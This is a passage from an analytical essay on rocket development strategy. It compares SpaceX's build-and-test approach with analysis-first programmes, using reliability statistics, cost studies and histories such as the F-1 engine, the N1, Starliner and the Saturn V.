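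These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Two listed in NIST's *NHPP power law* are that the team keeps making improvements during the test and that a smooth curve describes their effect well enough. The model also assumes that failures in separate periods are independent, and that test conditions stay the same and resemble real use. In an example from the National Research Council, engineers test a system in the cold, repair it, and then test it in the heat. It may fail more often in the second test even though it has fewer faults.

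Starship's reliability did not improve smoothly. After four successes, the change to V2 brought three failures in a row. A steadily flattening curve cannot describe a programme that replaces the vehicle partway through. The trial-by-trial formula can also put the initial chance of failure at an unrealistic 100 per cent when the first trial fails, as it did for both Falcon 1 and Starship. The Department of Defense advises analysts to deal with this by starting from a later success or grouping the trials.

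### The F-1 engine

Reliability-growth models suit engines better than whole rockets, because a team can fire an engine hundreds of times. The F-1 engine needed thousands of firings. Five F-1s powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket, each with about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. Each engine's injector, a plate with about 6,300 small holes, sprayed fuel and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber. If the burning synchronizes with pressure waves in the chamber, the waves grow and can destroy the engine, a problem called *combustion instability*.

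Rocketdyne, the F-1's manufacturer, started from the designs of smaller engines. *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) reports that 20 of the first 44 full-scale injector tests became unstable, with pressure swings larger than the average chamber pressure. A scaled-up injector from the H-1, another smaller engine, did no better. On 28 June 1962, instability destroyed a complete F-1, and Rocketdyne soon lost two more.

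Researchers had studied the problem for ten years without finding rules that a designer could use. In a memo that November, Wernher von Braun, who led NASA's rocket development, wrote that this had forced the industry into "almost a completely empirical approach", according to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023). Under the decision rule, more analysis alone was not worth much delay, because it would have barely reduced the chance of failure. Ground tests were more worthwhile, since a failure meant losing an engine and perhaps damaging the stand, but not losing a Saturn V.

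Rocketdyne ran about 3,200 full-scale tests during the F-1's development, including roughly 2,000 between October 1962 and September 1966 in an emergency programme called Project First. Engineers tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, the copper dividers that split the injector's face into compartments. But Oefelein and Yang found that over 90 per cent of the Project First tests used two closely related hole patterns with the same baffle layout.

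NASA also considered a larger parallel project. In January 1963 Brainerd Holmes, who ran its crewed programme, asked whether to start work on a backup for the F-1, but engineers persuaded him that it would distract from fixing the engine they had. That decision fits Nelson's conditions, because trying another injector was cheap compared with developing another giant engine.

Instability could begin at random, so a smooth firing was little evidence that an engine was stable. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines and timed how long the pressure waves took to die away. Instability lasted more than 1,600 milliseconds in early tests, but the final design recovered in under 100. According to NASA, the bombs saved a great deal of time and money because engineers no longer needed hundreds of firings to collect useful statistics. Engineers could also compare recovery times to see whether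 a change had helped, even if neither version destroyed itself, whereas an ordinary firing showed only whether the engine had become unstable.

Theory was still useful. Engineers calculated the effect of widening the fuel holes, one of the most important improvements, and university researchers studied how the waves formed. But engineers chose the flight design based on the test firings. In 1967, after the engine had qualified for crewed missions, Rocketdyne's William Brennan said that the causes of instability were "still not completely understood". All 65 F-1s that flew, on 13 Saturn V rockets, ran without combustion instability, according to GPS Daily's *Solving combustion instability and saving America's first trips to the Moon*.

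In 1993, three decades after the first F-1 explosions, Oefelein and Yang still considered full-scale test data the most reliable guide for designers. Simulation has improved a lot since then, so a modern team would probably need fewer firings, though we can't tell from the F-1 how many fewer.

### What a run of successes proves

If each flight has a chance p of failing, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. If p were any higher, such a long run of successes would be unlikely. For more than about 30 flights, the bound is close to

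3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

In early 2018, when Boeing was preparing Starliner, the Atlas V had flown 74 successful missions. If all of them count as flights of the same rocket, the upper bound on its chance of failure was about 4 per cent. Starship's last six flights were all successes by the usual public count, but they give an upper bound of 39 per cent by the exact formula, even if V2 and V3 count as the same vehicle.

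By the same formula, a company would need roughly 800 missions without a loss to demonstrate that it meets NASA's limit of 1 in 270 for losing a crew. That would take about 160 years at five flights a year, and more than 650 years at the ten-month interval that NASA plans for SLS. With one loss, the bound becomes roughly 4.7 ÷ n, and the company would need about 1,280 missions.

Earlier flights are weaker evidence about a rocket that has since been redesigned. A redesign could therefore make Starship safer while temporarily leaving SpaceX with less statistical evidence of its safety.

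The bound is also easy to misuse because it is cautious. The Atlas V's risk of failure was probably much lower than 1 in 25. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. An analyst who adds up the upper bounds for 50 parts will greatly overstate the risk, because all 50 parts are very unlikely to have failure rates as high as their bounds.

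### How analysis fills the gap

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using Bayesian statistics to combine a team's flight record with what it already knows about its vehicle. Suppose engineers estimate a failure chance of 1 in 200 from calculations and component tests, and trust that estimate as much as they would trust 200 flights. After 50 successful flights, their estimate improves to 1 in 250. Someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would estimate 1 in 52 from the same flights. Most of the engineers' confidence therefore comes from their analysis, and if they trusted it too much, 50 successes would do little to correct them.

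Analysts can estimate the vehicle's risk from the risks of its parts. A company can't fly a new capsule 3,000 times before carrying a crew, but it can operate a valve 3,000 times on a bench. If the valve never fails, the upper bound on its risk of failure is 1 in 1,000 per use. When the failure of any one of several parts would destroy the vehicle, analysts can roughly add the parts' risks, provided they are small. When two independent parts would both have to fail, analysts multiply the risks, so two valves that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million.

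The Department of Defense allows analysts to combine subsystem results in a similar way, but only if the tests use the same definition of failure as tests of the whole system and match real conditions. A valve that works 3,000 times at room temperature, for example, may still stick in space. Engineers must also keep good records of design changes and test subsystems together where the connections between them are riskiest.

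Engineers can also learn more from each test by going beyond normal conditions. NASA and Boeing loaded the SLS hydrogen tank until it split, which let them measure how much strength it had to spare. Dozens of flights at ordinary loads would have shown only that the tank could withstand those loads.

The National Research Council notes that, for satellites and other systems that engineers cannot test in operation, reliability growth can include improvements to a design before any physical testing. Engineers have to find faults in these systems through analysis or ground tests, as they did for the Webb telescope.

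The most dangerous step is assuming that failures are independent. If some condition disables both valves on one mission in 10,000, that is 100 times the one-in-a-million chance that they fail independently. Five Starliner thrusters failed on one approach to the space station in 2024, probably through a shared mechanism. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have put the chance of all five failing near zero.

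## Cost, schedule and reliability compared

People often cite *How to Solve Big Problems* as evidence that build-and-test has been worthwhile in practice. The paper compares 203 space missions. NASA ran 181 of them between 1963 and 2019, and SpaceX ran 22 between 2002 and 2021. The cost and schedule figures cover only some of these missions.

| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with cost data | 118 | 16 |
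| Average cost overrun | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| Share over budget | 9 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
| Missions with schedule data | 122 | 15 |
| Average schedule overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| Share that ran late | 9 in 10 | All |
| Average development time | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |

Development time runs from the decision to build, or the signing of the contract, to the first successful launch. Ansar and Flyvbjerg summarise their results as "10X cheaper and 2X faster", although 82.3 months is only 1.7 times 49.2. If they used their wrong date for Falcon 1's first success in the calculation, correcting it would add only a month or two to SpaceX's average.

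The gap in cost overruns is far too large to be due to chance. Based on the spread within each group, the average cost overrun is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way for NASA and 5 for SpaceX. The schedule overruns do not differ significantly, but with only 15 SpaceX missions, the test could easily miss a moderate difference. SpaceX builds things faster than NASA but is about as bad at predicting when they will be ready, and it has also missed its targets for Starship's flight rate. Ansar and Flyvbjerg suspect that Musk deliberately sets optimistic dates to motivate staff and attract customers.

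### What the comparison measures

For NASA, the overrun is the final cost compared with the estimate at approval. For SpaceX, it is the price the customer finally paid compared with SpaceX's bid. If SpaceX bids $100 million for a fixed-price contract and then spends $150 million, the customer still pays $100 million, so the recorded overrun is zero. An average close to zero is therefore expected from such contracts, however badly the work went. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on Starliner, but most of that would not count as an overrun by the same measure because Boeing, not NASA, bore the loss.

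Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that the unequal baselines favour SpaceX. They reply that a company could not underprice its work tenfold and stay solvent. That is a fair defence of the claim that SpaceX is much cheaper, but not of the 1.1 per cent overrun figure, because a company can survive many overruns of 50 per cent if its investors or other customers cover them.

The missions also differ in kind. Mars Observer carried eight scientific instruments and flew on an existing rocket, so most of its long development went into a spacecraft unlike anything SpaceX had built.

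Comparisons of launch prices have similar problems. Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, put the Space Shuttle at $54,500 per kilogram and Falcon 9 at $2,720, a twentyfold reduction. This compares the Shuttle's cost with Falcon 9's advertised price. Jones also divided that price by a payload of 22.8 tonnes, which Falcon 9 can lift only if SpaceX discards the whole rocket, according to SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026). With about 17 tonnes, a typical load when the booster lands, the same price comes to roughly $3,600 per kilogram, a fifteenfold reduction. That is still a very large reduction, even allowing for the Shuttle's ability to carry a crew and bring cargo home.

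A larger problem is that the 203 missions come from only two organisations. NASA and SpaceX differ in age, ownership, contracts, suppliers and missions as well as in their approach to testing. Data from more missions would give a more precise estimate of the difference in their results, but would not show which of these factors caused it.

Ansar and Flyvbjerg compare "bespoke" projects, which an organisation designs once for one purpose, with "platforms", which it repeats and adapts. This is a different comparison from analysis versus testing, because an analysis-first company can also build a platform. The Atlas V, for example, came from conventional engineering and has flown more than 100 times. The study's categories are also debatable. It classes the Shuttle as bespoke, partly because NASA could not keep updating it, even though it flew 135 times. If a system has to keep improving to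 count as a platform, we should expect platforms to do better.

The paper does argue that SpaceX learned through a series of experiments with rising stakes, which is close to build-and-test, but it supports this with a case history and does not test it statistically. It also mentions a fast one-off project, Apollo, which flew its first crew about seven years after Kennedy proposed the Moon landing, at a cost that the United States did not sustain.

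### What Falcon 9 would have cost NASA

SpaceX spent about $300 million developing Falcon 9 and $90 million on Falcon 1, and NASA verified both figures. According to a widely quoted NASA estimate, the agency would have needed between $1.7 billion and $4.0 billion to develop Falcon 9. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) explains where those numbers came from and how analysts later revised them.

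NAFCOM is a cost model based on past NASA and Air Force projects. Analysts enter the weight of each part and choose settings for factors such as management and the stability of the requirements. The model's database contained no commercial projects, so the analysts had to use the settings to represent SpaceX's way of working.

| Estimate | Contract | Test rockets included | Total, 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
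| First, traditional NASA approach | Cost-plus | 1 | $3,977 million |
| First, commercial approach | Cost-plus | 1 | $1,695 million |
| Revised | Cost-plus | 2 | $1,383 million |
| Revised | Fixed-price | 2 | $443 million |

Under a cost-plus contract, the customer reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee. The $1,695 million figure is probably a typo, because the detailed figures behind it add up to $1,659 million.

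NASA staff revised the estimates after visiting SpaceX. They learned that Falcon 9 used more Falcon 1 and off-the-shelf hardware than they had assumed. They also found mistakes in the weights, such as counting some of the structure as electronics and treating a composite section as metal. The revisions lowered the cost-plus estimate, even though it now included a second test rocket.

The two revised estimates differ by $939 million. About $483 million of that is the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected problems, all of which the analysts left out of the fixed-price version. Most of the rest comes from their assumption that the fixed-price version would have stable requirements, an efficient team, lean management and no government oversight.

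These assumptions may be right, but the analysts chose them when they already knew roughly what SpaceX had spent. Without the two test rockets, their fixed-price estimate is $299.9 million, almost exactly SpaceX's own figure. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model can explain SpaceX's costs. NASA also said it had not analyzed in detail why the original estimates were so far from the actual costs.

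SpaceX attributed its low costs to having a small workforce, needing little infrastructure and making most things itself. It estimated that each dollar it sent to an outside supplier really cost $3 to $5, because of the supplier's overheads and profit. It did not list frequent flight testing as a reason, though testing may have contributed indirectly, since some of Falcon 9's hardware came from Falcon 1, which SpaceX had debugged by flying it.

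The $390 million also excludes SpaceX's factory and launch sites. In an article on the National Space Society website, Musk counted them, along with the Dragon capsule, in a separate total of about $800 million.

SpaceX was certainly cheap, but when Ansar and Flyvbjerg concluded in 2022 that it was 4 to 10 times cheaper, they used early estimates that NASA had since replaced. Scientific American's *NASA Figures Show That Commercial Rocket Costs Less Than Half as Much* had already described the revision. Under the revised figures, a cost-plus programme would have cost about three times as much as a fixed-price one.

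### Rockets that worked the first time

Falcon 9 reached orbit on its first flight, in June 2010. United Launch Alliance (ULA) and Blue Origin, which work more conventionally than SpaceX, also reached orbit on the first flights of Vulcan in January 2024 and New Glenn in January 2025.

| Rocket | Announced or ordered | First reached orbit | Years, roughly | Flights needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1 | 2002 | 2008 | 6 | 4 |
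| Falcon 9 | 2005 | 2010 | 5 | 1 |
| SLS | 2010 | 2022 | 12 | 1 |
| Vulcan | 2015 | 2024 | 9 | 1 |
| New Glenn | 2016 | 2025 | 8 | 1 |
| Starship | 2016 | 2026 | 10 | 14 |

Blue Origin and SpaceX presented New Glenn and the first version of what became Starship in the same month, and New Glenn reached orbit 20 months earlier. The comparison is unfair to Starship because SpaceX deliberately stopped short of orbit on the first 13 flights, and because Starship is much larger and has a reusable upper stage. Even so, the table offers little evidence that build-and-test always gets a rocket to orbit sooner.

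The conventional companies also broke a lot of hardware, but in ground tests. A Vulcan upper stage exploded on a test stand in March 2023 after hydrogen leaked and caught fire. ULA strengthened the tank and postponed the first launch. Blue Origin lost engines in tests. Flight also exposed faults that the ground tests had missed. On Vulcan's second flight, part of a solid-fuel booster's nozzle fell off, though the rocket reached its planned orbit.

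A company that follows a pioneer can avoid many experiments. New Glenn lost its booster on its first flight and landed one on its second, while Falcon 9 did not land one until its 20th. It helped that Blue Origin had been landing a smaller suborbital rocket since 2015 and that SpaceX had already shown that an orbital booster could land.

Vulcan and New Glenn reached orbit on their first flights, but other carefully engineered rockets failed on theirs. Europe's Ariane 5 broke up in 1996 because its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without testing it on the new rocket's flight path. A number grew too large for the software to store, which shut down both the main guidance unit and its identical backup. Japan's H3 failed in 2023 when its second stage did not ignite.

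### The N1

The Soviet Union's N1 Moon rocket had 30 engines in its first stage, three fewer than Starship's booster. Its builders had no test stand large enough to fire the whole stage, so they relied on flights to test whether the engines worked together. They could not test-fire an engine and then install it, because some of its valves worked only once. Instead, they fired two engines from each batch of six and accepted the other four if those two worked.

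All four N1s failed while the first stage was still running:

| Launch | Usual explanation |
|---|---|
| February 1969 | Vibration caused a leak and fire, and the control system shut down the engines |
| July 1969 | Debris probably wrecked an oxygen pump; the rocket fell back and destroyed its pad |
| June 1971 | Exhaust and air flowing around the base made the rocket roll out of control |
| November 1972 | A planned shutdown of six engines probably sent a pressure surge through the pipes |

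Firing the complete stage on the ground would have had a good chance of exposing the first and last of these faults, and perhaps the second. It would probably have missed the roll, which depended on air flowing past the rocket. NASA, by contrast, fired the Saturn V's complete first stages on the ground before flying them.

The N1 shows the risk of skipping a cheaper test, such as firing the booster on the ground. The team then has to find the same faults with an expensive test, and it may run out of time or political support first. After the N1's second failure, nearly two years passed before the next launch. Soviet leaders stopped the programme in 1974, when engineers had a fifth rocket with improved engines almost ready. The N1 is sometimes cited as a warning against build-and-test in general, but SpaceX uses that approach and still fires its boosters on the ground before most flights.

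### The companies that disappeared

Several young companies have tried to do what SpaceX did with Falcon 1. Astra, which promoted cheap rockets and rapid iteration, made seven attempts at orbit between 2020 and 2022 and succeeded twice. It then retired the rocket, and its founders later bought the company back for a tiny fraction of its former value. Virgin Orbit reached orbit on four of its six flights, but filed for bankruptcy less than three months after its last flight failed in January 2023. ABL Space Systems lost one rocket in flight and another in a ground test, then left the satellite-launch business in 2024.

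People study SpaceX because it survived, and looking only at survivors makes a risky method seem safer than it is, an error called *survivorship bias*. If the fourth Falcon 1 had failed too, Ansar and Flyvbjerg would probably have had no SpaceX missions to compare with NASA's.

The cost of build-and-test also includes what failed companies spent. Suppose three companies try it, one succeeds after spending $390 million, and the other two each spend $200 million before they close. Investors have then paid $790 million for one working rocket, about twice what the successful company spent. A government or investor deciding which method to back has to count the failed companies' spending, although a customer can ignore it.

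Analysis-first programmes can also be left out of comparisons. NASA cancelled the X-33, a prototype for a reusable spaceplane, in 2001 after spending more than $900 million. It had never flown, and a hydrogen tank had failed in a ground test. If researchers measure development time up to the first successful launch, a programme like this has no figure to include in the average. A fair comparison would follow every programme from start to finish, including those that never flew.

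### Falcon 9's record

SpaceX counted about 620 Falcon 9 flights up to 31 March 2026. Two of them, the 2015 cargo mission and a July 2024 Starlink launch, failed outright. In the 2024 failure, an oxygen leak in the upper stage left 20 satellites in an orbit too low to survive. The success rate is therefore 99.7 per cent, or about 99.4 per cent if the failures also include the 2016 explosion on the pad and a 2012 mission that delivered NASA's cargo but lost a small secondary satellite. The 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure is about 1 per cent by the first count and 1.5 per cent by the second.

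SpaceX lost two of its first 29 Falcon 9s, counting the one on the pad, then flew more than 300 successful missions before a failure in 2024. Much of that run came after 2018, when the company introduced the Block 5 version and largely stopped making major changes. NASA had asked for seven flights of a settled design before putting astronauts aboard. Build-and-test may have produced a good design sooner, but the reliability figures come mostly from repeated flights of a nearly fixed design.

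The Atlas V has also never lost a mission outright, although in 2007 it left a pair of satellites in a lower orbit than planned. It has flown a little over 100 times, so the upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 per cent. Falcon 9's record is therefore stronger evidence of reliability, but it does not show that Falcon 9 is the more reliable rocket.

SpaceX could fly so often because it had become its own biggest customer. According to SpaceX, 122 of its 170 launches in 2025 carried Starlink satellites (the total includes Starship tests). ULA had no comparable stream of work for the Atlas V.

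### What Starship has cost

SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed on 20 May 2026 before selling shares to the public. Bloomberg Government reported the figure in *SpaceX Has Spent More Than $15 Billion on Starship Rocket* (2026). That is almost 40 times what SpaceX spent on Falcon 1 and Falcon 9 together, not adjusted for inflation. It is less than the $21 billion or more that SLS had cost by 2021, but building prototypes has clearly not made Starship cheap to develop.

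The filing gives research and capital spending for the whole space segment, which also includes Falcon and Dragon:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $1.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $3.0 billion | Nearly $1 billion |
| Capital spending | $1.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Starship flights | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The 2023 research figure is calculated from the growth rates in the filing, and the early 2026 figure is the Starship spending given in The Space Review's *Starships are meant to eventually fly* (2026). Reuters, in The Standard, wrote that all of the 2025 research money went to Starship, but SpaceX says only that these expenses "mainly" relate to it. SpaceX attributes the growth in capital spending, which is separate, mainly to launch sites for Starship. It is unclear how much of that construction the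 $15 billion includes.

Dividing the 2025 research spending by five flights gives an average of about $600 million per flight. An extra flight would cost much less, because the same budget also paid for designing V3 and for vehicles that had not flown yet. In early 2026 SpaceX spent about $11 million a day on Starship without flying it. Some of that paid for rockets the factory was still producing, so only part of it was a cost of delay, but a day's wait could easily cost more than the $2 million in the earlier example.

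SpaceX's research spending rose by $1,169 million in 2025. The company lists increases of $779 million for production, $218 million for launches and $185 million for engineering. Engineering accounted for less than a fifth of the increase in both 2024 and 2025. These figures suggest that as SpaceX tries to test faster, more of the extra money goes to building and launching hardware, though its total research spending could be split differently.

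Later accounts will be harder to compare with these. SpaceX said that once Starship delivered payload to orbit, the company would generally record the rocket's costs as assets and spread them over later years, instead of booking them as research. Flight 14 delivered the first working satellites in September 2026, so reported research spending may fall even if SpaceX spends just as much on the rocket.

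## Who can afford to lose a rocket

SpaceX kept flying Starships after losing four in the first half of 2025. After the second loss, the space consultant Tim Farrar told the US radio network NPR that most other companies would have had reason to reconsider their approach. SpaceX could continue partly because its engineers were skilled, but also because nobody had both the power and the motive to stop it.

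Risk tolerance sounds like a matter of temperament, but outsiders can observe most of what goes into it:

| | Starship test | Crew Dragon | Starliner | SLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a lost vehicle | SpaceX | SpaceX | Boeing | NASA |
| The next vehicle | Usually nearly finished | Several capsules built or in production | One other capsule | A year or more away |
| On board | Nothing, dummies or SpaceX's own satellites | Astronauts | Astronauts, or NASA's cargo | Astronauts |
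| Who explains a loss, and to whom | SpaceX, to the FAA and investors | SpaceX and NASA, to Congress | Boeing and NASA, to Congress | NASA, to Congress |
| Who can remove the people in charge | Musk, who controls the board | Musk; NASA's administrator | Boeing's board; NASA's administrator | The president; NASA's administrator |

SpaceX does not usually insure its rockets or satellites, according to its 2026 prospectus, so it bears the whole loss when one is destroyed. It can afford to because its internet and phone business, mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, according to The Space Review. A $100 million prototype would cost about 2 per cent of that. In 2008, losing one more Falcon 1 would have put the company out of business. NASA has also paid at least $3 billion of taxpayers' money for a version of Starship that will land astronauts on the Moon, The Standard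 reports.

Musk is also unusually hard to fire. According to the prospectus, he controls a class of shares that carry ten votes each and elect most of the board. A billion of his shares will vest only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and establishes a Mars colony of at least a million people. That incentive gives him much more reason to fear a slow programme than a few explosions. Junior staff may feel less safe. After the first Falcon 1 failed, Musk blamed a technician who turned out not to have caused the failure.

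SpaceX has to explain its failures, but the public judges it less harshly than NASA. The same NPR article attributes this to the public seeing such companies as private ventures, despite their billions in government contracts. SpaceX also leaves Starship tests out of the "mission success rate" in its prospectus, which covers Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy.

### What contracts reward

NASA has mostly paid for SLS through cost-plus contracts, which reimburse costs and add a fee, but it bought Crew Dragon and Starliner flights at fixed prices. Suppose a company expects a job to cost $1 billion and wants to earn $100 million. The result depends on the contract and the actual cost. The Space Review's *Reassessing NASA procurement strategy* proposes a compromise, the third contract below, in which the customer refunds perhaps half of any cost above the fixed price.

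| | If the job costs $0.9 billion | If it costs $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus, with a $100 million fee | Customer pays $1.0 billion; company gains $100 million | Customer pays $1.6 billion; company gains $100 million |
| Fixed price of $1.1 billion | Customer pays $1.1 billion; company gains $200 million | Customer pays $1.1 billion; company loses $400 million |
| Fixed price, with half the excess refunded | Customer pays $1.1 billion; company gains $200 million | Customer pays $1.3 billion; company loses $200 million |

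A fixed-price contract gives the company a reason to save money, and a cost-plus contract gives it very little, but neither gives it a clear reason to fly early and risk losing a prototype. A cost-plus contractor loses nothing when a prototype explodes, which should make it more willing to test, but the customer has to approve and pay for the prototype and then justify its loss. A fixed-price contractor pays for the loss itself, so it will fly early only if it expects the flight to save more than it costs.

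Payment by milestone adds to that caution. NASA pays its commercial crew companies in instalments as they complete agreed reviews and tests. A company that fails a test has to wait for its money, even if it learns a lot from the failure.

### Starliner under a fixed price

In 2014 NASA awarded fixed-price contracts of $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX to develop and fly their capsules. The fixed price did not lead Boeing to adopt build-and-test. It kept the methods of a cost-plus contractor and paid for the consequences. City Journal quotes the journalist Eric Berger as saying that Boeing "was used to spending other people's money".

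After Starliner's first uncrewed flight failed to reach the space station in 2019, Boeing set aside $410 million to repeat it at its own expense. The second flight needed another Atlas V, a new service module and months of work on the capsule. At that price, a company cannot treat flights as experiments. Boeing's losses on Starliner had reached $2 billion by the end of 2024, including $523 million that year, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Boeing's Starliner Losses Reach $2 Billion*. At $410 million each, $2 billion would have paid for about five extra test flights, though nobody at Boeing could have known in 2014 that the company would lose that money anyway.

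Even with the money, Boeing would have run short of rockets. ULA stopped selling the Atlas V in 2021 and kept a limited number for Starliner, so each extra test would have used up a rocket meant for a paying mission. Boeing also had less to gain than SpaceX from a better vehicle, because SpaceX sells Crew Dragon flights to private customers as well as to NASA. NASA is Starliner's only customer, and it plans to bring down the space station by about 2031. Boeing now puts all its new space investment into defence and national security, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Focuses Space Investment On Defense Amid Starliner Work*.

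Boeing has had other cases like Starliner. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the company bid aggressively low for several fixed-price development contracts, including the one for the new Air Force One, and then went over budget by billions of dollars. A company that has bid too low has a strong motive to skip tests, because each one adds to its loss.

NASA has also added to the fixed price. It wants a second way to reach orbit, so it can't easily let Boeing fail. In September 2026 it agreed to spend another $359 million on Starliner upgrades and on certifying a new rocket, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026). The next flight will carry cargo, and astronauts will not board before 2028. Emily B (2026) reports in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* that the launch date is January 2027 and that Boeing will reuse the capsule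 from the 2024 crewed flight.

Buying a service also left NASA knowing less about what it was buying. Investigators of the crewed Starliner flight found that NASA's hands-off approach had "left the agency without the systems knowledge" to certify the capsule confidently, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. SpaceX's capsule worked under the same kind of contract, with about as little involvement from NASA.

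### Crew Dragon and Starship

On 29 May 2020 a Starship prototype called SN4 exploded in Texas just after a static fire. The next day SpaceX launched two NASA astronauts from Florida in a Crew Dragon. The Texas explosion destroyed a steel tank, an engine and some ground equipment, and SpaceX was already well into building the next prototype. An explosion during the crewed launch could have killed both astronauts and ended the commercial crew programme.

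SpaceX developed Crew Dragon in a way that would have been familiar to Boeing's engineers. NASA set the requirements, watched tests, asked for extra ones and checked the evidence for each hazard. It also wanted seven flights of Falcon 9 in a fixed design before it would fly a crew on the rocket, while SpaceX was changing Starship's design from one prototype to the next.

SpaceX wasn't much faster than Boeing at this kind of work either, at least at first. NASA had hoped to have a certified capsule by December 2017. Cristina Chaplain of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that by January 2018 SpaceX had reported delays to at least one key event nine times and Boeing six. NASA did not certify SpaceX's Crew Dragon until November 2020.

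SpaceX still destroyed hardware in testing, but it did not look for faults by flying people. In April 2019, a Crew Dragon that had recently returned from the International Space Station exploded during a ground test of its escape engines, with nobody aboard. SpaceX reassigned other capsules already in production, fixed the fault and flew astronauts 13 months after the explosion.

One company used both methods in the same years. Its design ability was much the same in both programmes, so the methods probably differed because of how serious a failure would be and who would have to accept the loss.

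The comparison between Crew Dragon and Starship has several weaknesses. It assumes that the engineers on both projects had much the same ability, but different teams did much of the work, and NASA engineers with decades of experience of crewed flight in effect joined the Crew Dragon design team. Crew Dragon was also the more mature vehicle, since SpaceX had been flying the cargo version since 2010, whereas nobody had built anything like Starship. Engineers might sensibly use more prototypes for a new kind of rocket even if the stakes were equal. SpaceX also chose both projects and their designs, so it may have picked steel for Starship because it already intended to lose many ships.

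The Falcon 9 landing experiments avoid most of these problems because only the stakes changed within a single flight. The same team took no avoidable chances with the customer's satellite and then experimented freely with the used booster.

Starship is now going through the same change more slowly. Since September 2026 it has carried working satellites, and NASA intends to put astronauts in the lunar version. SpaceX's prospectus lists "public and regulatory tolerance for anomalies" among the things the company will have to manage as it moves from tests to regular service.

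### When the government accepted failures

NASA and the US Air Force used to lose rockets at a rate that would cause a scandal today. Jonathan McDowell told NPR that early NASA was "pretty adventurous and took a lot of risks".

The original Atlas, a nuclear missile that has little in common with today's Atlas V, failed on its first two test flights in 1957 and succeeded on the third that December. The Air Force built it in lettered versions. Atlas A had only the two outer engines, and Atlas B added a central engine that kept burning after the outer two dropped away. The factory and launch bases were built before the missile worked. Managers called this *concurrency*, and they accepted the waste because they feared that the Soviet Union would have such missiles first. An Atlas carrying an empty Mercury capsule broke up in July 1960, and another put John Glenn into orbit in February 1962.

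Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, had a worse start. Its satellites were supposed to drop capsules of exposed film for aircraft to catch. The Air Force called the satellites Discoverer and told the public they were for research. From February 1959 it launched 12 without getting a capsule back. It recovered the capsule from the 13th launch in August 1960, but that one held no film. The capsule from the 14th, recovered a week later, held film showing more Soviet territory than all the earlier U-2 spy plane flights had photographed. The Air Force had launched about every 44 days for a year and a half.

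President Eisenhower kept paying because a single success was worth so much, especially after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. Secrecy also helped, because reporters knew that Discoverer capsules kept getting lost but not that the country's best source of intelligence was being lost with them.

NASA had no such cover for Ranger, a series of probes meant to photograph the Moon before crashing into it. The first six flights failed between 1961 and early 1964, half as many failures as the Air Force had tolerated with Corona. After the fifth, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the project for NASA, replaced the project manager. The sixth reached the Moon, but its cameras did not work, and a House subcommittee held hearings. Ranger 7 sent back more than 4,000 pictures in July 1964.

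### Flying the whole Saturn V at once

Wernher von Braun's engineers in Alabama preferred to test rockets by adding one live stage at a time. On the first four flights of the Saturn I, they flew a live bottom stage with dummy upper stages. They planned to test the later and much larger Saturn V the same way.

George Mueller took over NASA's crewed programme in September 1963. Two of his staff soon told him that NASA was unlikely to land on the Moon before late 1971. On 1 November Mueller ordered *all-up testing*, a method he had seen the Air Force use with missiles. The first Saturn V would now fly with all three stages live and a real spacecraft on top.

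A simple model shows what Mueller stood to gain from all-up testing. Suppose each of three stages has an 80 per cent chance of working each time it is tried, until it first succeeds, and always works after that. Each stage then fails an average of 0.25 times before it succeeds, for a total of 0.75 failures. Adding one live stage at a time takes three successful flights plus the failures, or 3.75 flights on average. Flying all three live from the start takes one successful flight plus the failures, or 1.75. All-up testing saves two flights, but when a lower stage fails, the team also loses the live stages above it.

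The first Saturn V flew almost perfectly on 9 November 1967. The second, in April 1968, shook violently, two of its second-stage engines shut down early, and its third stage failed to restart. NASA traced the faults with ground tests and put three astronauts on the third flight, which went to the Moon that December. Von Braun, who had been sceptical, later said that NASA could not have landed by 1969 without Mueller's decision.

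Mueller wanted fewer flights, so this was not build-and-test in SpaceX's sense. He could risk it because NASA had fired the stages on the ground first. The Soviet N1 also flew with live upper stages, but without that ground firing, and its first stage failed four times, each time destroying upper stages that had not yet fired.

### After fatal accidents

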